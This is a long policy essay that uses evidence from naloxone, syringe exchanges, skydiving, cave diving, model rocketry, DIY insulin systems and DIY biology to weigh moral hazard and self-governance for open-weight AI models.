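Peet, Powell and Pacula (2024), in *Using Policy and Innovation to Improve Life-Saving Access to Naloxone*, studied laws that let pharmacists supply the drug without an individual prescription. Before 2016, when most people who wanted to use naloxone had to learn to inject it, the laws added only 1.4 pharmacy claims per 100,000 residents each quarter, or about 85 in a state of 6 million. So few extra claims seem unlikely to have raised emergency visits across a state by 15%, or to have prevented many deaths. But pharmacies were not the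 only source. A Baltimore programme that Doleac and Mukherjee describe gave out about 500 kits a year before 2015 and more than 9,000 in 2016.

In early 2016, a naloxone nasal spray that people could use without training went on sale. NBER's *Policy Changes and Pharmaceutical Innovation Combine to Increase Naloxone Access* (2025) reports that in states that already had naloxone access laws, pharmacy claims for the drug then rose by another 9.2 per 100,000 residents each quarter, and deaths from heroin and other non-synthetic opioids fell by 10%. In states that passed laws after the spray arrived, those deaths fell by 39%. Deaths from fentanyl and other synthetic opioids did not fall in either group.

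Peet and colleagues think the spray explains why earlier studies disagreed. It probably explains some of the disagreement, but not the fall in deaths that Rees and colleagues found in data ending in 2014. The 39% figure looks high, because it corresponds to one death prevented for every 20 extra pharmacy claims, and many people who get naloxone never use it. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that moral hazard cancels the benefit, since deaths fell most when people could get naloxone and use it easily.

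### What happened to individual users

Studies of individuals can test for risk compensation more directly. *Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training* (Colledge-Frisby, Rathnayake and colleagues, 2023) draws on 933 interviews with 189 people in Melbourne who injected drugs, conducted before and after they received the training. The raw average rose from 10.0 to 12.9 injections a week. After adjustment for changes in housing, income, drug treatment and other factors, the estimated ratio was 0.91, or 9% fewer injections after training (interval 0.69 to 1.20). People were also no more likely to use drugs alone, with nobody there to give them naloxone.

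The study is good evidence against a large increase in injecting, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. A 20% rise in injecting would cancel a 17% fall in the risk of death per injection. The study followed only the people who received the kits, although the kits mostly protect their friends. A fuller test would also track how the friends' behaviour changed.

*Randomized controlled pilot trial of naloxone‐on‐release to prevent post‐prison opioid overdose deaths* reports on a trial that gave some prisoners naloxone on release. Among those who returned a questionnaire, 54% of the naloxone group said taking part had led to safer heroin use, compared with 32% of controls. Respondents may have given the answer they thought researchers wanted, but the difference is the opposite of what risk compensation would produce.

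Naloxone may be an unusual case because it can put someone who is dependent on opioids into immediate withdrawal, which is very unpleasant. In *Nobody Wants to Be Narcan'd*, ten emergency department patients described being more careful with opioids when naloxone was available because they feared withdrawal. Ten interviews are too few to establish how common this is, but they suggest a limit to comparing naloxone with seat belts or software filters, which rarely have such unpleasant effects on the people they protect.

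### Syringe exchanges and overdose deaths

*Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction* (Packham, 2022) provides the strongest evidence for a harmful side effect in drug policy. It compared 79 American counties where 86 exchanges opened between 2009 and 2016 with counties that had none. After an exchange opened, new HIV diagnoses fell by as much as 18.2%, but opioid deaths rose by 21.6%. Each year, a typical county had about one fewer HIV diagnosis and two or three more deaths. The estimate for deaths is imprecise, with an interval of roughly 3% to 40%.

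In urban counties, HIV fell and the rise in deaths was not statistically significant. In rural counties, HIV barely changed, while deaths rose by about a quarter. Most of the increase in deaths followed exchanges that opened in 2013 or later, as fentanyl was spreading.

Packham suggests several explanations for the deaths. Free equipment makes injecting cheaper, and a public programme may lead users to expect leniency from the police. Clients also meet other users, who may introduce them to stronger drugs. Few clients may go on to treatment: at an exchange in Portsmouth, Ohio, only 1% accepted a referral. Packham had no direct data on how often people injected or whom they met, so the study cannot show whether the deaths came from existing users taking more risk, new users starting or something else.

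Packham tested the result by running 105 versions of the analysis with different samples and comparison groups. The estimated effect was an increase in opioid deaths in every version, and it was statistically significant at the 5% level in 76. The fall in HIV was less robust, reaching significance in only 24 versions, even at a looser 10% level. Newer methods for staggered openings gave similar results for deaths, so the flaw in older regressions probably doesn't explain the increase.

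Stacey McKenna, reviewing the study for R Street, raises a harder problem. Fentanyl reached counties at different times, and local workers may have opened exchanges when they saw it arriving. Deaths would then have risen with or without an exchange. Similar trends before the exchanges opened would not rule this out, because deaths could follow their normal trend until fentanyl arrived. Packham compared counties within the same state and with their neighbours, but fentanyl could reach one county before the next. McKenna notes that deaths jumped in the year the exchanges opened, which fits this explanation.

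Other criticisms are less serious. McKenna argues that leaving out exchanges that closed could bias the results towards places with the worst drug problems, but Packham found only two closures. The lack of information about each exchange's services matters more, because an exchange that gives out naloxone should affect overdose deaths differently from one that provides only needles. Some exchanges also operated unofficially before their recorded opening date, which would make the comparison less accurate.

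Packham's study justifies caution about opening syringe exchanges without naloxone or access to treatment, especially where fentanyl is common, but it does not establish that needles caused the deaths. A 2026 simulation from the University of Colorado, described by CU Anschutz, projects up to 6.9% more overdose deaths if syringe programmes lose federal funding, but that result depends on the modellers' assumptions about what the programmes do.

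### Seat belts, HIV drugs and parachutes

The modern argument over risk compensation began with cars. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers would respond to seat belts and other required safety features by driving less carefully. His estimates suggested that extra pedestrian deaths had cancelled out the lives saved inside cars. Doleac and Mukherjee cite two later studies. Cohen and Einav (2003) found that any moral hazard from seat belts was small relative to their benefit, while Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found that car insurance led to a large increase in traffic deaths.

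Insurance lowers the financial cost of a crash to the driver without making the crash less violent, and other people still suffer the injuries. Drivers wearing seat belts still have good reasons to avoid a crash, and most people soon stop noticing the belt.

HIV research has found both large and partial compensation. Using data from the early years of combination treatment, Lakdawalla, Sood and Goldman estimated in 2006 that effective treatment more than doubled HIV-positive patients' number of sexual partners and contributed to a large rise in new infections. Later research showed that patients whose treatment suppresses the virus do not transmit it sexually, so the same behaviour would now spread far less HIV.

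PrEP is medication that protects people who do not have HIV from catching it. It does not prevent other sexually transmitted infections, so rates of those infections help show whether people have changed their behaviour. In England's PROUD trial, some men received PrEP immediately and others waited a year. HIV infections were 86% lower in the immediate group, while rates of other infections were similar in both groups. In a large Australian programme, other infections rose by 41% after people started PrEP, but by only 12% after researchers adjusted for more frequent testing. People in that programme probably took somewhat more risk, but far too little to cancel the protection against HIV.

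Skydivers may have fully compensated for a safety device, at least for a while. An automatic activation device opens the reserve parachute if a jumper is still falling fast near the ground. After reliable versions spread in the 1990s, fewer jumpers died from opening no parachute or opening one too late. More died while landing under a working parachute, and for some years the total changed little. But jumpers were also switching to smaller, faster parachutes, which they might have done anyway. Total deaths later fell, so jumpers do not seem to have been keeping their overall risk constant.

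| Measure | Harm it reduces | Who bears any extra risk | How much of the benefit is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | Injury in a crash | The driver, passengers and people outside the car | Little, in later studies |
| HIV preventive medication | HIV infection | The user and sexual partners | Some, through other infections |
| Early HIV treatment | Illness and death from HIV | Mostly sexual partners | Possibly a large share |
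| Skydiving devices | Falls without an open parachute | Mostly the jumper | Possibly all, for some years |
| Take-home naloxone | Death from overdose | Mostly the user | No clear loss |
| Syringe exchanges | HIV and hepatitis C | Mostly the user | More than all, in one disputed study |

Compensation seems more likely when people notice the protection and gain something from taking more risk. A skydiver who lands faster gets a more exciting jump, whereas a heroin user gains little from an overdose that ends in withdrawal. Which danger had been holding people back also matters. If fear of HIV was the main reason someone used condoms, a drug that removes that fear will probably change their behaviour, but a drug that prevents a disease they never worried about will not.

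### Moral hazard in open-weight AI

None of these studies measured users of AI models, so they apply to open-weight AI only by analogy. The analogy also differs for users, developers and people who trust a model because someone has called it safe.

Safer-use guidance might make uncensored models seem legitimate and attract people who would otherwise stay away. The adolescent surveys are mildly reassuring about recruitment, but teenagers already know that heroin is dangerous and illegal. Someone who has just discovered uncensored models may have no firm opinion of them, so an official-looking guide could have more influence. Packham's suggestion about clients meeting other users is also relevant, because a forum that teaches newcomers to run models safely may introduce them to people who share tools for making sexual images of strangers.

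Where guidance appears should affect whether it attracts new users. A warning on an uncensored model's page mostly reaches people who have already found the model, whereas a beginner's guide on a host's front page advertises such models to everyone. A host could test whether guidance attracts new users by adding it to model pages in a random order and counting downloads by accounts that had never downloaded an uncensored model before. Those counts would exclude copies shared elsewhere, but they would be better evidence than the analogy with heroin.

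Existing users could also take more risk without any change in downloads. Someone who installs a filter for dangerous medical advice might start asking a model about drug doses instead of calling a pharmacist. To detect this, researchers would need volunteers to share records of their use, and would preferably assign the filter at random. Such volunteers are probably more careful than most users.

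Better defences could give developers an excuse for riskier releases. A company might publish the weights of a model with strong hacking abilities because hospitals and software firms now have better tools to protect themselves. This resembles car insurance more than seat belts, because the company gains users and attention from the release while a hospital whose defences fail bears much of the harm. If the defences halve the damage from each attack but the release more than doubles the number of attacks, the hospitals are worse off.

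It would be difficult to prove that safety measures had encouraged a developer to take more risk. When Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3, outsiders could not know whether it would have withheld them altogether without the extra safety controls. The delay could have made the release safer, easier to justify, or both. A developer's internal risk assessments would be more informative, particularly if they showed that managers had rejected one model and later approved a similar one because outside defences were in place.

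Users might also trust a "safe" derivative too much. Suppose a model gives 100 dangerous answers in 10,000, and a careful user catches half of them, leaving 50. A derivative that gives only 40 dangerous answers would leave 20 if the user kept checking. If the user stops checking because the derivative is labeled "safe", all 40 get through, and most of the improvement disappears. An unchecked derivative that gives 60 would leave the user worse off than the original model did. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident, so a label that was accurate for one version may be wrong for the next.

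In a Stanford experiment, people who had an AI coding assistant generally wrote less secure code than people without one, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistant had no safety label, so the experiment shows misplaced confidence in AI help, not a response to a safety measure. To test the effect of a label, researchers could give two groups the same derivative, tell only one group that it is "safe", and count the planted errors each group missed.

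## Accident records of self-governed pursuits where members bear the risk

Health workers, police forces and researchers started most of the programmes described so far. Cave divers, parachutists, amateur rocketeers and people with diabetes wrote their own safety rules, and some kept careful count of what went wrong. Their records are useful for thinking about open-weight users because no official had to be present for the rules to work. The comparison is limited, though, because in all four pursuits the person who breaks a rule is usually the one who gets hurt.

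| Pursuit | Main rules | Who could turn someone away | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave diving | Training, a continuous guideline, a gas reserve | Instructors, landowners, park staff | Better equipment, closed caves |
| Parachuting | Licences, supervised training, minimum opening heights | Drop-zone owners | Better parachutes and emergency care |
| Model rocketry | Factory-made motors only | Launch organisers | Motors became cheap and easy to buy |
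| Home-built insulin delivery | Dose limits in the software, users build their own system | Nobody | Better glucose sensors and pumps |

### Cave diving

A cave diver who runs short of gas can't swim straight up, as a diver in open water usually can, because there is rock overhead, and the way out may be hundreds of metres long. In 1974, 26 divers died in Florida's caves, according to the Australian website Cave Diving Down Under. Sheck Exley, a Florida diver, studied reports of such deaths to look for mistakes the victims had in common. In 1979 he published the results as *Basic Cave Diving: A Blueprint for Survival*, a booklet that paired safe practices with short accounts of people who had ignored them and died. X-Ray Mag's *Exley's 'Blueprint' Available for Free* reproduces the booklet's ten closing recommendations, the last of which is never to let overconfidence become an excuse for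 breaking the others.

*American Cave Diving Fatalities 1969-2007* (Buzzacott, Zeigler and colleagues, 2009) reports that before 1984 the training agencies agreed on three causes of most accidents. Divers failed to lay a continuous guideline back to open water, used more than a third of their gas on the way in, or went too deep for the gas they were breathing. In 1984 the agencies added two more rules, that every diver should have cave training and carry three lights.

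Under the rule of thirds, two divers who each start with three units of gas turn back when each has used one. If one then loses all his remaining gas, the other still has two units, one for each of them to get out, with nothing spare for a delay such as a tangled line or silt that hides the way. Potts, Buzzacott and Denoble (2016), in *Thirty years of American cave diving fatalities*, found 19 trained divers who ran out of gas even though breaking the rule had not contributed to their deaths. They suggest that solo divers and pairs consider keeping a larger reserve.

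Nobody can enforce these rules underwater, but the entrance usually has an owner who can set conditions for entry. At Peacock Springs, Florida State Parks allows only divers who show proof of certification to explore the caverns (*Wes Skiles Peacock Springs State Park*). The divers' own organisation, the Cave Diving Section of the National Speleological Society (NSS-CDS), manages Cow Springs and requires visitors to have cave certification, accident insurance and a signed waiver (*Property Management*). It also put up signs with a picture of the grim reaper at cave entrances to warn off untrained divers.

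NSS-CDS says that within seven years of opening its first instructor institute in 1980, it had issued 6,089 certifications and cave diving deaths had dropped to fewer than five a year. It credits its own teaching for the drop. Potts and colleagues counted 161 diving deaths in American caves between July 1985 and June 2015. From the first 15 years to the next 15, deaths fell from 66 to 23 among untrained divers but rose from 30 to 37 among trained divers.

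Those numbers could result from successful training as well as from failed training. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 trained cave divers and 10 in 1,000 untrained ones die each year. A population of 2,000 trained and 8,000 untrained divers would have 82 deaths, two of them among the trained. If 9,000 of the 10,000 were trained, there would be 19 deaths, nine of them among the trained. Trained divers would go from 2% of the dead to 47%, although neither group's risk had changed. Nobody can calculate the real risks, because nobody knows how many divers are trained and how many are not. *A Temporal Comparison of 50 Years of Australian Scuba Diving Fatalities* reports a similar shift for scuba diving in general, with certified divers rising from 64% of the dead before 2000 to 81% afterwards.

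Some trained divers may also have become careless. In *Cave Divers Are Mortal!*, Bozanic (2005) describes people who dive two or three times a week and begin to skip safety checks, and others who dive only on holiday and lose their skills. He also mentions age and new equipment, such as underwater scooters. Potts and colleagues found that 27 of the 67 trained divers who died had broken at least one rule. The other 40 had apparently broken none, so following every rule might have prevented fewer than half of these deaths.

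Buzzacott and colleagues compared trained and untrained divers among 368 deaths between 1969 and 2007. Sixty percent of the untrained divers had broken the guideline rule, compared with 12% of the trained ones. This suggests that training changes behaviour, but it cannot show how much a guideline lowers the risk of dying, because there are no figures for divers who went in without one and survived. The files were also hard to interpret, and two reviewers initially agreed only about half the time on which rules a diver had broken.

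The rule about lights shows how little we can learn from such records. Of the divers who died, 45% had too few lights, but the reviewers thought this contributed to only three deaths. The rule may prevent accidents without leaving evidence that it did, or it may be mostly a nuisance.

Buzzacott and colleagues say that restricted access and better equipment might explain the decline as well as training does. The three Florida caves with the most deaths (111 of the state's 287) now admit only trained divers. Bad publicity and the cost of equipment may also have kept people away.

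Australia's record is more striking, and the same explanations apply. Cave Diving Down Under lists 17 deaths between 1969 and 2025, 11 of them before the end of 1974, and none between 1984 and 2010. According to Buzzacott and McDonald's *The Cave Divers Association of Australia (CDAA)*, after the early deaths near Mount Gambier some people called for a ban, many landowners closed their caves, and the government agreed to consider voluntary regulation before it legislated. Divers founded the association in September 1973, graded the caves by difficulty and tested anyone who wanted to enter them. Some popular caves then reopened to divers who had passed.

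The association can suspend, fine or expel its members. The state forestry office's permit for a cave called Hell's Hole requires a group of at least four, including one who has dived there before. Rangers often wait at the surface to check, and the government has prosecuted divers for breaking access conditions. Every member can lose access to a site after a breach, so divers have a reason to object to another diver's recklessness even when it endangers only him. Buzzacott and McDonald say that most members follow the rules and show little tolerance for those who don't. Buzzacott was an officer of the association, and their article was partly a pitch to landowners, but the incentive they describe is believable.

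American divers also made the displacement argument when some people lobbied to close Eagle's Nest, a deep Florida cave where several divers had died. Representatives of the diving organisations recommended treating it as an advanced site, open only to people with suitable training and experience. X-Ray Mag's *Eagles Nest access news* warned that closing it could make things worse because untrained people would break in. This warning is also a prediction rather than a finding.

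### Parachuting and BASE jumping

Unlike cave divers, skydivers need somebody to fly them up, and that person can refuse. The United States Parachute Association (USPA) issues four grades of licence, from A to D. Under USPA's *Basic Safety Requirements*, students must train under a qualified instructor until they earn an A licence, and must wear a device that opens the reserve parachute automatically. Students and A-licence holders must open their parachutes at least 3,000 feet above the ground. More experienced jumpers can wait until 2,500 feet and land closer to obstacles. Nobody may jump within eight hours of drinking alcohol.

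The businesses that run the drop zones, rather than the association, do most of the checking. For example, Skydive Perris' *Safety Requirements* asks for current USPA membership, a signed logbook and a reserve parachute that is in date. USPA's *SIM Introduction* says that "self-regulation" means each jumper is responsible for himself or herself, and that USPA authorises nobody to control skydiving on its behalf. The Federal Aviation Administration also sets rules for the flights and certifies the pilots, the aircraft mechanics and the riggers who look after parachutes.

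Parachutists know roughly how many jumps they make, so they can calculate a death rate. USPA's *How Safe is Skydiving?* gives deaths and estimated jumps for every year since 2004. From 2004 to 2008 there were 117 deaths in 12.8 million jumps, or 0.91 per 100,000. From 2021 to 2025 there were 65 in about 18.5 million, or 0.35 per 100,000. Single years are less informative, and the rise from 9 deaths in 2024 to 16 in 2025 could easily be chance.

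The number of jumps is an estimate from a survey of members, and those who respond may jump more than those who don't. The Dutch figures are more reliable because they come from a national registry. *The ground is the limit* reports 26 deaths in 2,096,866 jumps between 1995 and 2020, or 1.2 per 100,000.

Skydiving also became safer in other countries. *Recreational Skydiving*, a review of studies, gives a Danish death rate of 5 per 100,000 jumps for 1979 to 1983. Sweden's rate was 1.7 over the 40 years to 2003, but 0.8 in the last ten years of that period. This makes it hard to credit any one association's rules, since the same parachutes were on sale everywhere. USPA doesn't claim all the credit either, and *U.S. Skydiving Fatalities Hit Record Low in 2024*, in its magazine Parachutist, cites equipment, training, emergency response and a better safety culture.

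The association was also slow to collect information about nonfatal accidents. Until 2026, instructors had to report only a few kinds of incident, such as a student jump on which the automatic device fired. Parachutist's *Rating Corner* (2026) admits that this left many lessons undocumented and says instructors must now also report student injuries.

BASE jumpers use parachutes too, but they jump from buildings, antennas, spans (bridges) and earth (cliffs) rather than aircraft. Outside's *Oh Chute* tracks deaths in the sport, which has no governing body. Without a pilot to refuse beginners, anyone who can reach the edge of a cliff can jump. The best-known figures come from Kjerag, a cliff in Norway, where Søreide and colleagues found nine deaths in 20,850 jumps between 1995 and 2005. That is 43 deaths per 100,000 jumps, which *Injuries in extreme sports* reports as 0.4 per 1,000.

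The death rate per jump at Kjerag was nearly 50 times that of American skydiving from 2004 to 2008. This estimate is rough because it rests on only nine deaths, but even the low end of the range consistent with them (about 20 to 80 per 100,000 jumps) is more than 20 times the skydiving rate. Søreide and colleagues put the risk of death or injury at five to eight times that of skydiving. Injuries far outnumber deaths, so they must account for this much smaller ratio. About 1 in 250 jumps at Kjerag ended in a non-fatal accident, five to six times the injury rate in the Dutch registry.

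The comparison also depends on whether risk is measured per jump or per year. A skydiver who makes 200 jumps a year at the 2004–2008 rate has a yearly risk of death of about 0.18%. A BASE jumper who makes 40 jumps a year at the Kjerag rate has a yearly risk of 1.7%, which is roughly nine times as high, whereas the risk per jump is 50 times as high. Neither ratio measures the effect of a gatekeeper, because the two activities differ so much physically. A skydiver at normal falling speed takes about 17 seconds to fall from 3,000 feet to the ground, which is usually enough time to open a reserve parachute. Someone who steps off a 500-foot cliff reaches the ground in about six seconds if nothing opens, and may hit the cliff even if the parachute does open.

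*BASE Jumping in the Lauterbrunnen Valley*, a study of accidents at a popular Swiss site, describes 150 skydives as the usual, informal minimum for a first BASE course. Most of the injured and dead whose experience was known had met it, and more than 80% had made over 50 BASE jumps, so inexperience was not the main problem. Wingsuits, which let a jumper glide close to the rock, may have mattered more, since 45% of the casualties were wearing them. The United States Parachute Association requires skydivers to make 200 jumps before wearing a wingsuit, but BASE jumpers have no such requirement.

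Over ten years, 39 people died in the valley in somewhere between 50,000 and 200,000 jumps, so the death rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 78 per 100,000 jumps. Participants often go uncounted in activities where nobody controls access.

Most BASE jumpers start as skydivers, and some presumably take up BASE jumping because they want more danger than a drop zone allows. Strict rules could therefore improve skydiving's accident record partly by pushing the boldest jumpers into BASE jumping, where their accidents are counted separately. A model host that bans uncensored models could achieve an equally good record in the same way, by sending users of those models to other hosts.

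### Model rocketry

In the 1950s, amateur rocketeers mostly made their own fuel, and it often blew up. Time magazine's *Hobbies* describes burns and blindness from mixtures of sulphur and zinc dust, and lead pipes packed with match heads that burst into shrapnel. It also reports the National Association of Rocketry's estimate that home-made rockets had killed or maimed one in seven of the children and other amateurs who tried to build them. This figure is hard to believe, because Time doesn't explain how the association arrived at it and nobody could have known how many teenagers were mixing fuel in their garages, but many of them undoubtedly got hurt.

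G. Harry Stine, a civilian scientist at the White Sands missile range, kept getting questions from young people who wanted to build rockets like the V-2. In 1957 he wrote a magazine article about the dangers, which led to a partnership with Orville Carlisle, who wanted to sell safe, standardised motors (Gizmodo's *The Dangerous Origins of Model Rocketry*). Their firm was the first to manufacture model rockets and motors. Vern Estes then built a machine that mass-produced the motors, according to the Museum of Flight, and Stine founded the association in the same year.

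The current version of the National Association of Rocketry's *Model Rocket Safety Code* permits only commercially made motors. Members also promise not to tamper with the motors, to use no metal in the nose, body or fins, and to launch electrically. If a rocket fails to launch, they disconnect the battery and wait 60 seconds. The light materials limit the harm if a motor explodes, because a paper tube throws out bits of paper instead of metal.

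The motors probably did more for safety than the code. Hobbyists no longer had to mix fuel, the most dangerous step, and they gave up very little, because most wanted to build and launch rockets, not do chemistry. A motor cost as little as 25 cents in the mid-1960s. The motors also reached people outside the association, which had about 2,000 members at the time. Estes' company took in about $1.3 million a year, or $650 per member, so most buyers must never have joined. They still got a copy of the code, which manufacturers packed with their kits and motors.

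The National Association of Rocketry says that hobbyists have launched more than 500 million model rockets and that the safety code has "almost totally eliminated accidents and injuries". That may well be true of model rocketry as the association defines it, which excludes home-made motors, so a boy who loses a finger mixing fuel is not counted. The right measure would compare injuries from all amateur rockets before and after 1957, but the association's estimate for the 1950s is far too crude to use as a baseline.

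The nearest equivalent of the factory-made rocket motor for open-weight AI would be a ready-made product that spares hobbyists a step in which they often damage safeguards by accident. A fine-tuning tool, for example, might automatically check the model's refusals and restore any that the training had weakened. If it were the easiest tool to use, people would adopt it even if they didn't care about safety, much as children bought Estes motors. It would be no use to someone who wanted to remove the refusals, just as factory motors were no use to a teenager who wanted an explosion.

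### Home-built insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so they have to take it. Too little insulin leaves their blood glucose high, which damages organs over years and can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Too much can cause a seizure or unconsciousness within hours. By the early 2010s, many patients wore both a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, but they still had to read the sensor and adjust the pump themselves, day and night.

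Volunteers wrote software to connect glucose monitors to insulin pumps. Dana Lewis, Scott Leibrand and Ben West published a design called OpenAPS in 2015, and others later made phone apps called AndroidAPS and Loop. The developers could not supervise the strangers who would use their code, so they built many of the safeguards into the software. OpenAPS mostly raised or lowered the pump's background insulin for half an hour at a time, and if the connection failed, the pump went back to its normal settings. OpenAPS also capped how much extra insulin could build up in the body. AndroidAPS added a series of stages that users had to complete before they could turn on full automatic control.

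The volunteers also had each user assemble the app from the published code and enter their own settings, rather than handing out finished systems. They did this partly because people ought to understand a device that could kill them, and partly because distributing a finished medical device would have needed regulatory approval. The requirement also screened out anyone unwilling to spend several evenings on it.

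Selection bias is the main problem with the early evidence. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 people for six months after they started using Loop. The share of time their glucose stayed within the target range rose from 67% to 73%. Reports of severe low glucose fell from 181 per 100 person-years in the three months before the study to 18.7 during it. A drop that large can't all be due to Loop. People may start looking for a better system just after a bad episode, and would then have had fewer episodes anyway. The participants were also better than most at managing their diabetes before they began.

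The CREATE trial avoided this problem by assigning people at random. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* describes the design, in which some participants at four sites in New Zealand used an open-source algorithm for 24 weeks while the others used a pump and a sensor without automatic control. Burnside and colleagues published the results in 2022. Time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% among the 44 people using the open-source system and fell from 58% to 55% among the 53 controls. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (9 to 19), or more than three hours a day. Nobody in either group had severe low glucose or ketoacidosis.

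Forty-four people had no emergencies over 24 weeks, but that is only about 20 person-years. The true rate could still be as high as 15 per 100 person-years, which isn't far below the rate that Lum and colleagues recorded among Loop users. CREATE is strong evidence that the algorithm controls glucose well but only weak evidence about rare accidents.

Other studies have similar findings but are small. Gawrecki, Zozulinska-Ziolkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and glycemic outcomes of do-it-yourself AndroidAPS*, made safety their main outcome. *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* reports that none of their 12 participants had severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis in 12 weeks. The review also covers a British comparison of 30 people with home-built systems and 38 with a commercial one, in which neither group had any ketoacidosis. Wilkinson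 and de Bock (2023), in *Analysis of "Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System"*, discuss a randomised trial of AndroidAPS in 20 people. The trial raised no safety concerns, and glucose control was similar to that with commercial systems.

Accidents have happened outside trials. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned patients about unauthorised diabetes devices after one person received too much insulin. An unapproved receiver had repeatedly sent falsely high glucose readings to an open-source dosing system. The software's limits make such errors less dangerous but cannot detect a wrong sensor reading. In 2023 the FDA cleared a version of Loop for general use, which brought part of the community's work under regulation.

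None of these studies tested the dose limits or the requirement to build one's own system. Testing them would require comparing versions with and without each, and no ethics committee would allow a trial without the limits. CREATE supplied participants with the equipment, which suggests that people can do well without having chosen to build anything.

Anyone with the code can remove the dose limits, just as anyone with an open-weight model can remove its refusals. Diabetics have an excellent reason to keep the limits because their own health is at risk, while a person who removes a model's refusals to harass somebody faces no comparable risk.

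### What the norms contributed

The insulin software and the rocket motors would probably have prevented harm even in a community with weak norms, because people wanted the safer product for its own sake. In cave diving and parachuting, the effect of norms is much harder to separate from the effect of gatekeepers. Divers get trained partly because they believe in training and partly because a park ranger will otherwise turn them away. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing caves that introduced certification checks in different years, as economists do with state naloxone laws, but they would need to know how many people dived in each cave, and hardly anyone kept those numbers.

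But the norms may have mattered most because they made it possible to control who could dive. The Australian landowners reopened their caves because divers had agreed on a test and were willing to punish one another for ignoring it. A landowner acting alone could have locked the gate but would not have known whom to let in. Legal pressure also helped, since the divers knew the government might legislate if they failed to govern themselves.

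Much as a landowner can require training before entry, a model host could ask people to complete a short course before downloading a model with dangerous abilities, and a community could help decide what the course should cover. The host would have less control than the rangers who turn untrained divers away from the cave at Peacock Springs, because anyone who downloads the model can give a copy to someone who hasn't taken the course.

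### The communities that left no record

These four cases are a biased sample. People study cave divers and skydivers because their organisations lasted for decades and published accident reports. A group that failed to control its risks may have lost its site, its insurance or its members before anyone wrote its history.

Studying only the clubs that survive can make useless rules look effective. Suppose 100 clubs each adopt a rule that does nothing, and over the next few years deaths happen to halve in 20 clubs and double in another 20. If landowners shut down the clubs where deaths doubled, a researcher who looks only at surviving clubs will find 20 successes and no failures. Timing can also make rules look more effective than they are. Divers in Florida and Mount Gambier organised during the worst years they had ever had, so some improvement was likely whatever they did.

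One of the few recorded failures of self-governance comes from BASE jumping. In 1980 the US National Park Service began issuing permits for jumps from El Capitan, a cliff in Yosemite, but it ended the scheme within months, complaining that jumpers had ignored the conditions. This episode is known because a government agency was involved and the cliff is famous, whereas most small groups that tried and failed to agree on rules would have left no record.

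Records of online communities are even easier to lose. When the owner of a chat server deletes it, the arguments about what members should do with their models usually disappear too, along with any warnings that nobody followed. A surviving forum with ten years of careful safety advice therefore may or may not be typical of such communities.

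## Case histories of self-governed communities that can harm outsiders

A cave diver who breaks the gas rule endangers himself and perhaps his partner. An amateur biologist who lets a dangerous microbe escape, a hacker who publishes a flaw in hospital software, or an online drug market that sells guns can injure people outside the community. Members of all three communities have written rules for themselves, but their reasons for following them have little to do with their own physical safety. In that respect they are closer to open-weight users than divers are.

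### Do-it-yourself biology

Do-it-yourself (DIY) biologists run experiments, including genetic engineering, in homes and shared community laboratories. *About DIYbio.org* traces the movement's main organisation to a 2008 meeting of about 25 people in a Cambridge pub. In April 2009 iGEM, a student competition in genetic engineering, stopped admitting amateur teams because of safety liability, and the amateurs responded by organising a safety working group.

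In 2011 DIYbio delegates met in London and San Francisco and drafted two codes of ethics. On safety, both groups wrote only "Adopt safe practices", and nobody has formally revised either text since, according to *DIYbio Code of Ethics*. The codes also commit members to peaceful purposes, but they contain no guidance on whether a particular microbe is safe to keep in a kitchen.

*Ask a Biosafety Expert*, a service launched in January 2013, let anyone submit a biosafety question online. Volunteers, mostly university safety officers, discussed each question and published an answer. According to the service's closure notice, they often knew too little about the person's workspace to be sure what to recommend. *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* (Mehlman, Conlon and Pearlman, 2023) attributes the closure to the cost of liability insurance. A helpline for people who fine-tune models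 could run into both problems.

Community laboratories have more control because they own the equipment. Mehlman and colleagues report that most allow only Biosafety Level 1 work, which poses no significant risk to people or the environment, though at least one in California allows Level 2, which can pose moderate hazards. BioCurious, in Silicon Valley, forbids injecting anyone and requires modified organisms to stay in the laboratory. Its safety committee can approve, change or reject an experiment that uses an organism not on its approved list (*Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*). In 2011 Genspace, in New York, recruited outside experts to answer safety questions and review projects, according to The Scientist's *DIYbio: Low Risk, High Potential*. These laboratories can do no more than expel a member, who can then continue the work at home.

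The FBI also watched the movement as it grew. Agents raided basement laboratories in 2004 and 2008, but from 2009 the bureau mostly sent observers to meetings and helped with safety training. Some laboratories now tell agents about their experiments in advance. *Make your own laboratory* (Eireiner, 2025) describes how Canada's public health agency went further and hosted national summits for DIY biologists in 2016 and 2020. Nobody knows how well the American arrangement would survive an emergency. Megan Palmer, a biosecurity researcher quoted in CISAC's *Collaborating on biotech policy*, expects the real test to come with a "triggering event". These biologists were never entirely beyond official reach, so their record cannot show what norms achieve alone.

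### Injections and home-made vaccines

In October 2017 Josiah Zayner, a trained biophysicist who sells gene-editing kits, injected his arm on a live stream with DNA intended to make his muscles grow. The injection almost certainly had no effect. Four months later the chief executive of a small company, Ascendance Biomedical, injected himself on stage with an untested herpes treatment. Zayner complained that the company was making biohackers "look like idiot scammers", according to MIT Technology Review's *A biotech CEO explains why he injected himself*. *A Biohacker Regrets Publicly Injecting Himself With CRISPR* (Zhang, 2018) reports that he also blamed himself. He said people now saw such stunts as a way to get famous and kept trying to outdo one another, and that somebody would eventually get hurt.

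Zayner went on selling the kits. He argued that people would otherwise make the materials themselves, underground and with less knowledge, whereas customers who buy openly can ask him questions. This is the usual argument for harm reduction, but Zayner profits from the sales. A 2019 California law requires a warning label on gene therapy kits, but Mehlman and colleagues cite a report that no product on sale met the law's definition of a gene therapy kit.

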